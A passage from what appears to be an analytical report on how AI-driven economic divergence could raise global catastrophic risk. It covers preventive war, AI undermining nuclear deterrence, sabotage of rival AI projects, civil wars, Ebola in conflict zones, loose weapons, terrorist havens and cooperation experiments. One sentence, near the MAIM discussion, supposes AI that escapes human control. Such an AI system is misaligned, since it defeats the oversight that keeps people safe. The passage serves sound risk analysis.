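One finding does suggest that a growing lead could be dangerous. *Gravitating toward War* (Hegre 2008) separated the effect of the ratio between two countries' power from the effect of how much power each has. Unequal pairs fought less, but powerful countries fought more because they have more reasons to fight and are better able to. When only one country's power grows, the second effect is larger, so the risk of conflict rises. An AI boom could therefore involve the United States in more conflicts even though fewer countries could hope to defeat it.

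### Why a declining state might attack

The timing of a change in power may matter more than the balance itself. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why states ever fight, since war is costly and some peaceful settlement would leave both sides better off. One answer is the commitment problem, in which nobody can make a side that is growing stronger keep its promises. The same problem may also explain why rebels fight when a government loses aid.

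Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 a year for three years. If they fight, the winner gets all the remaining value, and each side takes a one-time loss of 10. One state has a 0.5 chance of winning today but will have only a 0.2 chance from next year. If it fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140. To keep the peace, its rival can offer it at most the whole 100 this year. After that, the rival will concede no more than the declining state could then expect from fighting, which is 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. The declining state therefore gets at most 130 from peace, which is less than the 140 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

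| Chance of winning now | Chance from next year | Value of war now | Most that peace can offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 140 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 140 | 170 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 | 100 |

If the state's chance of winning falls only to 0.4, it can get as much as 170 from peace, so it has no reason to fight. A state that starts at 0.05 expects only 5 from war, so its rival can easily offer it enough to keep the peace. In this example, a state whose chance of winning is below about 0.37 would never attack, even if it expected to be helpless next year.

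The three-year limit exaggerates how safe this is. Over thirty years, the state with a 0.05 chance would expect 0.05 × 3,000 − 10 = 140 from war, so it might fight after all if it was about to become helpless. That happens because the cost of 10 is trivial compared with thirty years of benefits. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analysed a version in which war permanently destroys part of whatever the states are fighting over. If they care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when:

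D × (1 − d) > d

Here D is the fall in the state's chance of winning, and d is the share that war destroys. If d is 10%, D must exceed about 11 percentage points. A state with a 5% chance of winning can't meet this condition, because its chance can fall by at most 5 points.

Fast shifts in power between near-equals are therefore more dangerous than a widening lead over states that are already weak. But exact equality has no special importance. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Kim and Morrow (1992) argue that a predictable shift has the same effect on a rising state's demands whether it brings that state to 70%, 100% or 130% of its rival's strength.

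Some statistical evidence supports the commitment problem. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, estimated how likely each country was to win future wars and found that countries whose chances were improving were more likely to be attacked. But ordinary economic divergence shifts power very slowly. In the IMF's high case, AI raises American output relative to that of low-income countries by only about 2.6% over ten years, which would hardly change any country's chance of winning a war.

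### Weak states that gain a new weapon

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that large, rapid shifts in power come mostly from military programmes rather than economic growth. In their model, a state never starts a programme that everyone can see, because it knows its rivals would attack. Secret programmes are more dangerous. A state may hope to finish one before anyone notices, so its rivals may attack without proof that one exists.

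Poorer countries can become targets in this way. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the 2003 American invasion of Iraq as a preventive war to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons. Inspectors later found no active nuclear programme. Israel and the United States also bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran was nearly as powerful as the United States, but a nuclear weapon would have made either much harder to coerce. A wider gap could make such attacks easier and more tempting, while giving weak states more reason to seek a bomb.

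New weapons can also upset the balance of power between two poor neighbours. Bas and Coe modelled the spread of military technology and found that war is more likely if one side expects the other to get a weapon first. In one of their examples, the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand, some Māori groups acquired European guns before their rivals did, and the fighting killed perhaps 20,000 people.

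In 2020, Azerbaijan used drones bought from Turkey and Israel to help defeat Armenia in six weeks. Military AI could spread just as unevenly, since a great power may supply it to one side of a dispute but not the other. This danger would not show up in figures for the average gap between rich and poor countries.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Poor countries that have nuclear weapons are the main exception to the argument that weak states have little power left to lose. Pakistan's average income is below $2,000 a year, but it has roughly 170 nuclear warheads. North Korea may have about 50. Neither could conquer a rich country, but either could inflict severe damage on an attacker. If AI enabled a rival to destroy those weapons, either country could go from fairly safe to nearly helpless within a few years.

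AI might help an attacker find mobile missile launchers in satellite images, track submarines, guide missile interceptors or break into the networks that carry launch orders. In a 2018 report for RAND, an American research organisation, Geist and Lohn concluded that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by 2040, though the experts they consulted disagreed about how likely this was.

A disarming attack would have to work almost perfectly. If a country keeps 50 warheads in separate places and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Even at 99% per warhead, at least one would survive about 40% of the time. The defender can also build decoys, move its missiles more often or add warheads. But a government that believes its interceptors can stop two or three missiles might take the risk.

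Fear of such an attack could be dangerous even if nobody intends one. Pakistan or North Korea might keep missiles ready to launch or let local commanders decide when to fire, which would make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Fearon shows that no peaceful settlement is stable if:

(chance of winning when attacking first) − (chance of winning when attacked) > combined cost of war to both sides

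The losses from war are measured as a share of what is at stake. A nuclear deterrent normally makes an attacker's expected losses far too high, but an attacker that expects to destroy the deterrent also expects much smaller losses. Fearon doubts that leaders often face such an extreme case. He thinks an advantage from striking first mostly makes other causes of war worse.

The historical evidence is encouraging but thin. Great powers fought about one war a decade over the past five centuries, according to Levy's *War and Peace* (2017), and arguably none since 1945. Fearon notes in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) that this peace has coincided with the nuclear age. With only one such period, nobody can tell how much of the peace is due to nuclear weapons. If much of it is, AI that made deterrents unreliable could be one of the most serious ways a technology gap could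 raise global catastrophic risk.

The risk of war depends on gaps in military AI between particular rivals, which may have little to do with average income. Pakistan's main rival is India, another poor country. Russia and China have far more to fear from American AI than most low-income countries do, because they have large nuclear arsenals to protect. Poor countries still have less money for defenses such as submarines, decoys and secure communications.

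### Attacks to stop a rival's AI

A country might also fight to stop a rival from building powerful AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state that builds AI far more capable than people could lose control of it, endangering everyone's survival, or keep control and dominate everyone else. The paper therefore predicts that states will disable any AI project that threatens them, first with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and perhaps later by bombing data centres. It calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

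The commitment problem explains why a state might take that risk. If a state expected its chance of winning a war to fall from 0.5 to zero, Powell's formula implies that it would attack unless war destroyed at least a third of what was at stake. A nuclear war between great powers would probably destroy much more than that. MAIM therefore relies on states being able to sabotage an AI project without starting such a war.

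Critics doubt that deterrence could prevent war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race but warns that it could lead to military escalation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task.) If developers protected their projects well enough against cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead.

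MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in what a state has to observe. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that it can hardly miss. Under MAIM, a state would have to attack before the danger arrives, based on a training run it may know little about. Satellite images easily reveal a large data centre, but it is hard to tell from them what the centre is used for. Debs and Monteiro's model suggests that this sort of uncertainty leads to mistaken attacks.

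Leaders' beliefs about AI could affect the risk of war as much as its actual capabilities. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash analyse which conditions could tempt a state to attack before a rival develops AGI. Discussing their work in *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) points out that people who advise governments face a dilemma, because leaders need to understand how powerful AI could become, but those who do may be more willing to attack a rival that is about to build it.

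Two RAND publications discuss ways to reduce the danger. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to build defences that would let it survive the transition to AGI, whichever country gets there first. This should make a rival's progress less frightening and an attack less tempting. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race to AGI. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that threaten every player, such as AI that escapes control.

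These scenarios mainly concern the United States and China, which own most of the computing power. Most poor countries have neither an AI project worth attacking nor the means to attack someone else's. They could still suffer if a great power built data centres on their territory, since a rival might consider those safer to bomb than data centres in Virginia or Beijing.

### The nineteenth-century gap

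Industrialisation is a historical test of whether a wider gap makes war more likely. Western incomes pulled far ahead of the rest of the world's in the century before the First World War, but that war began among the industrial powers, not between rich and poor countries.

Fearon recounts that German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing military strength, which made them more willing to risk war. Russia was much poorer per head than Germany, so they feared a poorer country catching up. If Russia had fallen further behind, Germany would have had less reason to fight. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war on its own. Kim and Morrow write that large wars usually start as small ones and expand when other powers join, as happened after Austria attacked Serbia.

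Wars between industrial and poorer countries were often one-sided. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, British and Egyptian troops killed more than 10,000 people and lost about 50. By a common estimate, Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. Poorer countries sometimes won, as Ethiopia did against Italy in 1896 with the help of imported rifles, but most victims of colonial conquest were in the poorer countries.

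A wide gap can also produce peace on terrible terms for the weaker state, a harm that does not show up in a count of wars. In the worked example, the state with a 0.05 chance of winning avoids war by accepting as little as 5 out of 300. In 1854 Japan opened ports to American ships without a battle because its government knew it could not defeat the American navy.

The Second World War complicates the claim that the worst wars happen between near-equals. Japan's average income was roughly four times China's when it launched its full-scale invasion in 1937. The war killed an estimated 14 million or more Chinese people, which meets Baum's threshold of 10 million deaths for a global catastrophe. Japan's lead did not make the war short, because China was too large to conquer quickly and its government refused to surrender.

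Conquest has since become harder to sustain. International law forbids it, nationalism makes people resist foreign rule, and rebels can buy cheap weapons. The United States was vastly richer than Afghanistan and still left in 2021 after twenty years of war. Much of the difficulty was controlling the population, which takes many soldiers for many years. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons might let an occupier control a population with far fewer soldiers, which could make conquest easy for rich countries again.

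## How trouble in poor countries could become a global catastrophe

Studies of civil war and state failure estimate how likely a country is to break down, but not how often a local war grows into a disaster on the scale of 10 million deaths. That could happen if an epidemic spread unchecked in a war zone, a collapsing state lost control of its weapons, terrorists found a refuge, or outside powers joined the fighting. A large enough war could also, in principle, kill 10 million people without spreading.

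### How deadly civil wars are

By most accounts, the Second Congo War was the deadliest conflict since the Second World War. It began in 1998, officially ended in 2003 and involved eight countries and more than 25 armed groups, according to *Rumor as ethical vernacular*. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, used household surveys to estimate that 5.4 million more people died between August 1998 and April 2007 than would have died in peacetime. Disease and hunger killed most of them.

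That number depends heavily on how many people would have died anyway. The aid organisation assumed a normal death rate of about 1.5 per 1,000 people a month, the average for sub-Saharan Africa. The Human Security Report Project argued in 2010 that Congo's rate had been higher even before the war. In a country of 60 million people, raising the assumed rate from 1.5 to 2 removes 360,000 deaths a year from the toll. With the higher rate, the estimate for the last six years of the surveys fell from 2.8 million to about 0.9 million. Using census and voter records instead, the demographers André Lambert and Louis Lohlé-Tart estimated only about 200,000 excess deaths from 1998 to 2004.

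| War | Estimated deaths, including indirect deaths where counted | Share of 10 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Congo, 1998–2007 (highest estimate) | 5.4 million | 54% |
| Congo, 1998–2004 (lowest estimate) | 200,000 | 2% |
| Syria, 2011–2024 | about 600,000 | 6% |
| Tigray, Ethiopia, 2020–2022 | 300,000 to 600,000 | 3% to 6% |
| South Sudan, 2013–2018 | 383,000 | 4% |
| Yemen, 2015–2021 | 377,000 | 4% |

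None of these wars killed 10 million people, but the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in nineteenth-century China, killed an estimated 20 million or more. If the highest estimate for Congo is right, about a tenth of the population died, and the same share of Nigeria's population today would be more than 20 million people. Such a war would pass the numerical threshold for a global catastrophe, though most of the world might escape it.

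### Epidemics in war zones

Health workers stop Ebola mainly by finding each infected person, following everyone that person met and isolating those who fall ill. Fighting interferes with this work. In 2018 Ebola broke out in North Kivu, a province of eastern Congo with dozens of armed groups. Conflict helped delay its detection by three months, according to research summarised in *The impact of conflict on infectious disease*. By June 2020 the outbreak had killed 2,280 people, even though responders had a vaccine with an estimated efficacy of 97.5%. *Estimating the impact of violent events on transmission in Ebola virus disease* notes that models based on earlier outbreaks had projected at most 1,295 cases, a total the outbreak had passed by spring 2019.

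*The Impact of Different Types of Violence on Ebola Virus Transmission* (Kelly, Wannier and colleagues, 2020) estimates how violence affected the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. An outbreak grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. It averaged 1.06 in the affected districts. In the three weeks before a typical case, the district had about three violent events, which together raised the reproduction number by 0.10. Without them, it would have been 0.96.

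That small difference matters because it compounds each time Ebola passes from one person to the next, which takes about two weeks. Over a year, a reproduction number of 1.06 would quadruple the rate of new cases, whereas 0.96 would cut it by nearly two thirds. Violence may have decided whether the outbreak grew or died out. But the 95% range for its effect on the reproduction number runs from 0.05 to 0.15, and at the lower end the outbreak would have kept growing slowly even without violence. Some of the link could also come from Ebola increasing violence, since places with more cases get more responders for people to attack.

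Attacks on the Ebola response did more harm than ordinary fighting. Five events aimed at the response within three weeks were associated with a 52% higher reproduction number, compared with an 18% increase for eight other violent events. Most of the events aimed at the response involved civilians, for example attacking health workers or disrupting funerals. People in North Kivu distrusted outsiders and the government because of decades of war and neglect, but a government can also lose its people's trust without a war.

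A much larger outbreak is now under way in the same region. By 2 December 2026, Congo had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to the World Health Organization's (WHO) *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The Bundibugyo virus is a rarer relative of the one that caused the 2018 outbreak, and it has no approved vaccine or treatment. ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026) reports that genetic sequencing suggests the virus began spreading in February, three months before anyone declared an outbreak.

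Fighting has repeatedly disrupted contact tracing. In early November, attackers killed 66 people in the town of Cantine-Aloya and burned down three health facilities. Three Ebola patients fled, along with 1,000 of the contacts health workers were monitoring (Cullinan, *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response*, 2026). Officials blamed the Allied Democratic Forces, an Islamist group. A week later, the UN's Ebola coordinator said the group had recently been killing more people than the virus (allAfrica, *DR Congo Ebola Outbreak*, 2026).

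Some failures had causes other than war. According to *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, the laboratory test in Bunia, the nearest large city, detected only the more common Zaire species. Clinicians also mistook some early cases for malaria or typhoid, and unpaid health workers later went on strike. *The cost of blind spots* also links late detection to the closure of USAID in 2025. The worst Ebola epidemic so far, which killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016, mainly struck three countries at peace.

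The evidence from outside Congo is more encouraging. Uganda had 20 confirmed cases and 2 deaths, according to *Beyond Ebola Virus in the Largest Documented Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak*, and declared its outbreak over on 28 July. Travellers and evacuated health workers took the virus to France, Germany and the Netherlands without starting large outbreaks. An infected traveller died in Kenya in October, but WHO reported in mid-November that Kenya and Nigeria had found no further cases since its previous update. Uganda is a poor country, so containing Ebola evidently depends more on a working health service than on a high national income.

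The present outbreak would have to become about 1,600 times deadlier to kill 10 million people, which is very unlikely because Ebola spreads through bodily fluids. A virus that spread easily through the air could kill that many even without a war to help it spread. Covid-19 spread from Wuhan, a large city in a strong state at peace, and WHO estimates that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. War probably adds the most danger when a new disease is contagious enough to threaten the world but slow enough for a competent early response to stop it.

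### Weapons from a collapsing state

The Soviet Union had about 35,000 nuclear weapons at thousands of sites when it broke up in 1991 (Allison, 2012, *What Happened to the Soviet Superpower's Nuclear Arsenal?*). Dick Cheney, then US defence secretary, pointed out that if Moscow kept control of 99% of 25,000 weapons, it would still lose 250. A single bomb in a large city could kill hundreds of thousands of people. That is fewer than 10 million, but the economic damage and any retaliation could turn the attack into a global catastrophe.

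Russia Matters (2021) reported that, thirty years after the Soviet collapse, nobody had discovered a Soviet nuclear weapon outside Russia. Tactical weapons, some of which would fit in a duffel bag, were the most useful to a thief. The Russian military brought 14,000 of them back from the other republics, mostly during 1992. The Russian analyst Alexander Golts called the officers who did this "the unknown heroes" (Salon, 2012).

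Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus also had about 3,200 strategic warheads, most of them on missiles aimed at the United States. A CIA list in the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016) gives a slightly higher total of 3,429. Ukraine considered keeping its warheads as protection against Russia, but agreed in 1994 to give them up in return for reactor fuel, American aid, and Russian and American assurances about its borders. By the end of 1996, all three countries' warheads were in Russia.

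American money helped secure and destroy Soviet weapons. In 1991 Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend $400 million on this work, which became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme and lasted for decades. According to DTRA, the Pentagon agency that runs it, the programme destroyed missiles that carried up to 7,616 warheads, improved security at 24 nuclear storage sites and found civilian work for more than 22,000 weapons scientists. It also paid for more than 600 shipments of warheads to safer storage or destruction.

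The programme's share of the credit is less clear. Most of the tactical weapons were moved before it had spent much money, and Moscow had begun withdrawing some of them even before Congress acted. Allison, who helped run American policy on the Soviet arsenal at the Pentagon in 1993, gives much of the credit to the professionalism of Russian officers and nuclear workers. He also writes that after thirteen years the work of securing Russia's weapons and nuclear material was only half done. Enough material for 44,000 bombs was still vulnerable to theft, so the success must be partly due to luck or a shortage of capable thieves.

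Nobody can be as confident about the material as about the weapons. In 1994 the United States removed 600 kilograms of enriched uranium from Kazakhstan. Russian authorities had not known it existed, and the Americans counted 4% more than local officials had estimated, according to Harvard Magazine. Police in several countries seized small amounts of stolen nuclear material during the 1990s and may have missed an unknown amount more.

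The Soviet case is also an imperfect guide to the future. In September 1991 the CIA judged the controls on strategic weapons generally adequate unless there was a major crisis, such as a nationwide civil war. Russia had no such war, and although its nuclear scientists went unpaid, the army's chain of command survived. The diplomacy would be harder to repeat. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022 despite its assurances, so a government that inherited nuclear weapons today would have good reason to keep them.

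Syria is a better example of what happens to weapons during a long civil war, though its arsenal was chemical. Its government said it had given up all its chemical weapons after 2013, but it had kept some. Inspectors and the new authorities found a hidden stock after the government fell (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, 2026). The world had therefore lost track of these weapons for more than a decade. By September 2026 the authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026), and in November they destroyed a first missile (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026). But the deadliest chemical attack of the war, near Damascus in 2013, killed at most about 1,400 people, thousands of times fewer than 10 million.

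Only a few poor countries, such as Pakistan and North Korea, have weapons that could cause a global catastrophe if their governments lost control of them. Most of the countries at risk of civil war have no comparable weapons.

### A refuge for terrorists

A group that controls territory can train fighters and run a laboratory without worrying about the police. Al-Qaeda planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 from Afghanistan, where it also tried to develop biological weapons. James Piazza's *Incubators of Terror* (2008) studied 197 countries from 1973 to 2003 and found that those with chronic state failure were more likely to host groups that attacked other countries. Bridget Coggins's *Does State Failure Cause Terrorism?* (2015) found that most failing states had no particular tendency towards terrorism. The exceptions were states at war or in political collapse.

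Lawless places are often poor bases for terrorist groups. Internal al-Qaeda documents that researchers at West Point published in 2007 describe its members' struggles in Somalia in the early 1990s. Local clans distrusted them, supplies were expensive and bandits threatened them on the roads. Kenya, which had a weak but functioning government, suited them better because it had banks, airports and foreign targets. Even Afghanistan had a government, the Taliban, which ruled most of the country and protected al-Qaeda.

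The terrorist group that did the most advanced work on chemical and biological weapons was Aum Shinrikyo, a sect based in Japan, a rich and orderly country. It had a lot of money and members who were trained scientists. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people, and its attempts at biological attacks failed. Al-Qaeda's biological programme in Afghanistan never produced a usable weapon. A refuge in a war zone offers secrecy, but these weapons also require specialists and equipment that are scarce there.

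AI could weaken this barrier if it replaced some of the missing expertise. The United Nations panel on AI warned that advanced systems may help novices misuse biotechnology. The best experiment so far has found little sign of this. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

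Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones are far more capable. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower risk threshold, which concerns help with known types of chemical or biological weapon. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic adds safeguards when a model reaches the lower threshold, but reaching it does not prove that a novice using the model would succeed in a laboratory. Nobody has published a similar trial with the models of late 2026.

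If AI did make such weapons easier to build, the connection with poor countries might weaken. Someone who no longer needs a team of experts also has less need for a training camp, and could work in a rich country where equipment is easier to buy. The danger would then come directly from AI, and the income gap would add little to it.

### Outside powers

Neighbours and great powers join civil wars to protect allies, seize resources or keep a rival out. Once they have troops on opposite sides, an accident or a desperate ally can draw them into fighting each other. The Korean War is probably the best example. In 1950 two rival governments fought over a poor, divided country. American and Chinese armies then joined the war, and Soviet pilots secretly flew against American ones. Two to three million people died. The American commander, Douglas MacArthur, wanted to extend the war to China, but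 President Truman dismissed him, and the great powers kept the fighting on the peninsula.

Later wars have also stayed contained. The eight countries in the Second Congo War were all African, and none had nuclear weapons. The war in Syria was more dangerous because American, Russian, Turkish and Iranian forces all operated there. Turkey shot down a Russian warplane in 2015, and American strikes killed Russian mercenaries in 2018. Neither incident led to a wider war, partly because Russia and the United States had a hotline to prevent accidental clashes.

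The precedent for a local conflict becoming a global catastrophe is 1914, when Austria's attack on Serbia grew into a world war within days. But Austria and Serbia were separate states, and the great powers already had alliances that committed them to fight. A civil war in Chad or Haiti would involve no such commitments, but one in Pakistan might draw in India, China and the United States, because all three would worry about who controlled its nuclear weapons.

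It is unclear how AI-driven divergence would affect foreign intervention in wars. Rich states with cheap drones could join a distant war without risking their own soldiers, so they might intervene more often. But a government that loses a drone has much less reason to retaliate than one that loses a pilot, and poorer neighbours might no longer be able to afford interventions like those in Congo.

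### From extra wars to added risk

How much AI-driven divergence adds to global catastrophic risk depends heavily on the chance that a local war becomes a global catastrophe. Suppose 50 fragile states each have a 2% chance of a new civil war every year, for an average of one new war a year. If divergence raises each state's risk by a tenth, to 2.2%, there will be an average of 0.1 extra wars a year, or one every ten years. The added annual risk of a global catastrophe is then 0.1 times the chance that a war leads to one.

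| Chance that one war leads to a global catastrophe | Added risk per year | Added risk over a century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | about 0.01% |

An added risk of 1% over a century would justify a large effort to prevent it, while a risk of 0.01% would rank far below many other dangers. Both rows assume the same number of extra wars, so better research on the causes of civil war could not show which row is right.

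We can't settle this from history either. Fearon and Laitin counted 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999, and none caused a global catastrophe. If each war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, the probability of no catastrophe in 127 wars would be 0.999^127, or about 88%. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the probability would be 99.9%, so the record barely helps us choose between the two. It does make a chance much above 2% per war implausible, but ruling out 1 in 1,000 with similar confidence would take about 3,000 wars without a catastrophe, or about 3,000 years at one new war a year.

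Individual countries also differ widely from the average. Suppose a civil war in one nuclear-armed state has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a global catastrophe, and a civil war in any of 49 other countries has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If all 50 are equally likely to have a war, the nuclear-armed state accounts for about 95% of the total risk. AI's effect on that country's stability would then matter far more than its effect on the income gap between rich and poor countries in general.

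The extra tenth is also an assumption, and the effect could go the other way. If AI raises incomes in fragile states, as the IMF's models predict, it might lower their risk of civil war by a tenth. By the same arithmetic, global risk would then fall by between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 a year.

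## How unequal gains affect agreements on shared dangers

A wider income gap could also raise global catastrophic risk without violence, by stopping governments from working together against dangers such as pandemics. Poorer countries might refuse to help because they felt cheated of the gains from new technology. But richer countries could afford to offer them more, which might make agreement easier. The outcome depends partly on whether rich countries can contain the danger on their own.

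### Whose help matters

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that individual efforts can combine in different ways. Sometimes only the best effort counts. If a pedestrian collapses, one bystander can call an ambulance, and a second call adds nothing. In other cases efforts add up, as when passengers bail water out of a leaking boat. In still others the weakest effort decides the result, as when one careless tenant leaves the front door open and makes a whole block of flats insecure.

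The economist Scott Barrett has applied this distinction to states. Three of his examples in Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) show the differences: one country with a good space programme could deflect an asteroid for everyone, cuts in greenhouse gases add up across countries, and polio can spread again from any country that fails to eliminate it.

Suppose that a rich, a middle-income and a poor country make efforts of 10, 5 and 1 against a shared danger. The table shows how much protection they get if AI lets the rich country double its effort, and if the poor country then halves its own in protest. (The numbers are invented.)

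| Efforts | Best effort counts | Efforts add up | Weakest effort counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 5 and 1 | 10 | 16 | 1 |
| 20, 5 and 1 | 20 | 26 | 1 |
| 20, 5 and 0.5 | 20 | 25.5 | 0.5 |

The poor country's protest halves the protection against a danger like polio, however much the rich country spends at home. It has no effect on protection against an asteroid, and hardly any on protection against a danger where countries' efforts add up.

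A protest of this kind would also hurt the country that made it, just as a tenant who leaves the building's front door open puts his own flat at risk. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that people would free-ride (leave the effort to others) least when the weakest effort determines the result and most when the best effort does. Their experiments strongly confirmed this.

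When a poor country is a weak link, the reason is therefore more likely to be a lack of money or more urgent problems than resentment. Richer countries can often solve this with funding. They helped fund the eradication of smallpox, and the last natural infection was in 1977 in Somalia, a very poor country then at war with Ethiopia.

### Experiments with unequal groups

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski et al., 2008) describes a game designed to study how groups deal with a shared danger. Six students each received €40. In each of ten rounds, they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, which had to reach €120. If it fell short, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the version, of losing whatever money they had left. If everyone gave €2 a round, the group reached the target exactly and each player kept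 €20.

At a 90% risk, a player who gave nothing in a group that failed would keep only €4 on average, yet only half of the groups reached the target. At a 50% risk, one group in ten reached it, and at a 10% risk, none did.

Those players all started with the same amount. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, introduced inequality into the version with a 50% risk. They put 240 students into 40 groups of six. A computer made everyone's choices for the first three rounds. In half of the groups, it took €2 a round from every player, leaving each with €34. In the other half, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the others, leaving the three "poor" players with €28 each and the three "rich" ones with €40. Players in some groups could also announce, at two points in the game, how much they planned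 to give, but these pledges weren't binding.

| Type of group | Reached the target without pledges | Reached it with pledges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The poor players had little reason to share the remaining cost equally. If everyone gave €2 in each of the last seven rounds, a poor player would end up with €14. If nobody gave anything, he would have an even chance of keeping €28, which is also worth €14 on average. A rich player would end up with €26 in the first case and an average of €20 in the second. Groups therefore did better when the rich gave more. Counting the first three rounds, rich and poor players in successful unequal groups each contributed about €20. In unequal groups that failed, rich players contributed €12.83 on average and poor players €18.17.

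Players also disagreed about what was fair. In a questionnaire after the game, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich ones agreed that the rich should contribute more.

With only ten groups of each type, the experiment is weak evidence that inequality makes groups fail. If inequality had no effect, a drop at least as large as the observed one, from five successes to two, would occur by chance about 17% of the time. Results for equal groups differed even more between the two experiments. At the same risk of loss, one in ten succeeded in Milinski and colleagues' experiment and five in ten in Tavoni and colleagues'. The effect of pledges is also uncertain, but *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication helped even culturally mixed groups.

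Later experiments disagree about the effect of inequality. Milinski and colleagues, in a second study in 2011, and Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2013) found no significant effect on groups' success. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2017), every group reached the target, whether its members started with equal or unequal amounts of money. Players in the unequal groups started with between €20 and €60, and the poorer ones contributed a larger share of their money, sometimes twice as large. This was possibly because they faced a 90% risk of loss, so a poor player who let the group fail could expect to keep almost nothing. If so, poor countries may accept an unfair deal when the danger is grave enough.

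The largest of these experiments, with more than 1,600 participants, suggests that the effect depends on the task (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026, *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*). In one version, two players received 48 points between them each round, and both earned a reward if together they put at least 24 into a common pot. With 24 points each, they could give 12 apiece. With 36 and 12, the richer player might think it fair for each to give 12, which would take everything the poorer one had, while the poorer player might think each should give half, or 18 and 6. Unequal pairs reached the target less often than equal pairs, particularly in the early rounds, and unequal groups of four did badly throughout.

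However, inequality raised the players' total earnings when the reward grew steadily with their contributions and the richer player's points were also worth more. AI could create this combination by making rich countries both wealthier and better at tasks such as developing vaccines. A wider gap might then help where any extra effort is useful, but do harm where countries must agree on how to share the cost of meeting a fixed target.

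### From students to states

In these experiments, some players could be richer only if others were poorer, whereas in the IMF's models AI makes every region richer. Tavoni and colleagues' poor players had €28, compared with €34 for players in the equal groups, so the results mix the effect of having less money with the effect of having less than others in the group. An experiment closer to the IMF's models would leave some players with €34 and give the others €50. Tavoni and colleagues' poor players had also paid in the first three rounds while the rich paid nothing, so they may have been reacting to past unfairness more than to the gap itself.

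The gap between rich and poor players in the laboratory was also small, at 1.4 to 1. The three rich players could just reach the target on their own by giving €4 in every remaining round, but each would then keep only €12, less than the €20 they could expect if nobody gave anything. A country 25 times richer than its partners might find it worthwhile to pay for everyone.

Unlike students, governments also answer to voters and companies, negotiate for years, and can pay or punish one another. Tavoni and colleagues warn against reading too much into their results, noting that climate change involves far more uncertainty than the game and that its damage will fall unevenly. Uncertainty alone can make cooperation fail. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that groups usually avoided a shared loss if they knew exactly how much they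 had to contribute, but usually failed if they knew only a range.

The experiments make it plausible that unequal partners find it harder to agree on fair shares, and that talking helps. They can't show how often that difficulty would stop states from agreeing. Past treaties are better evidence on this question, although there are few of them and each had several causes.

### The nuclear bargain

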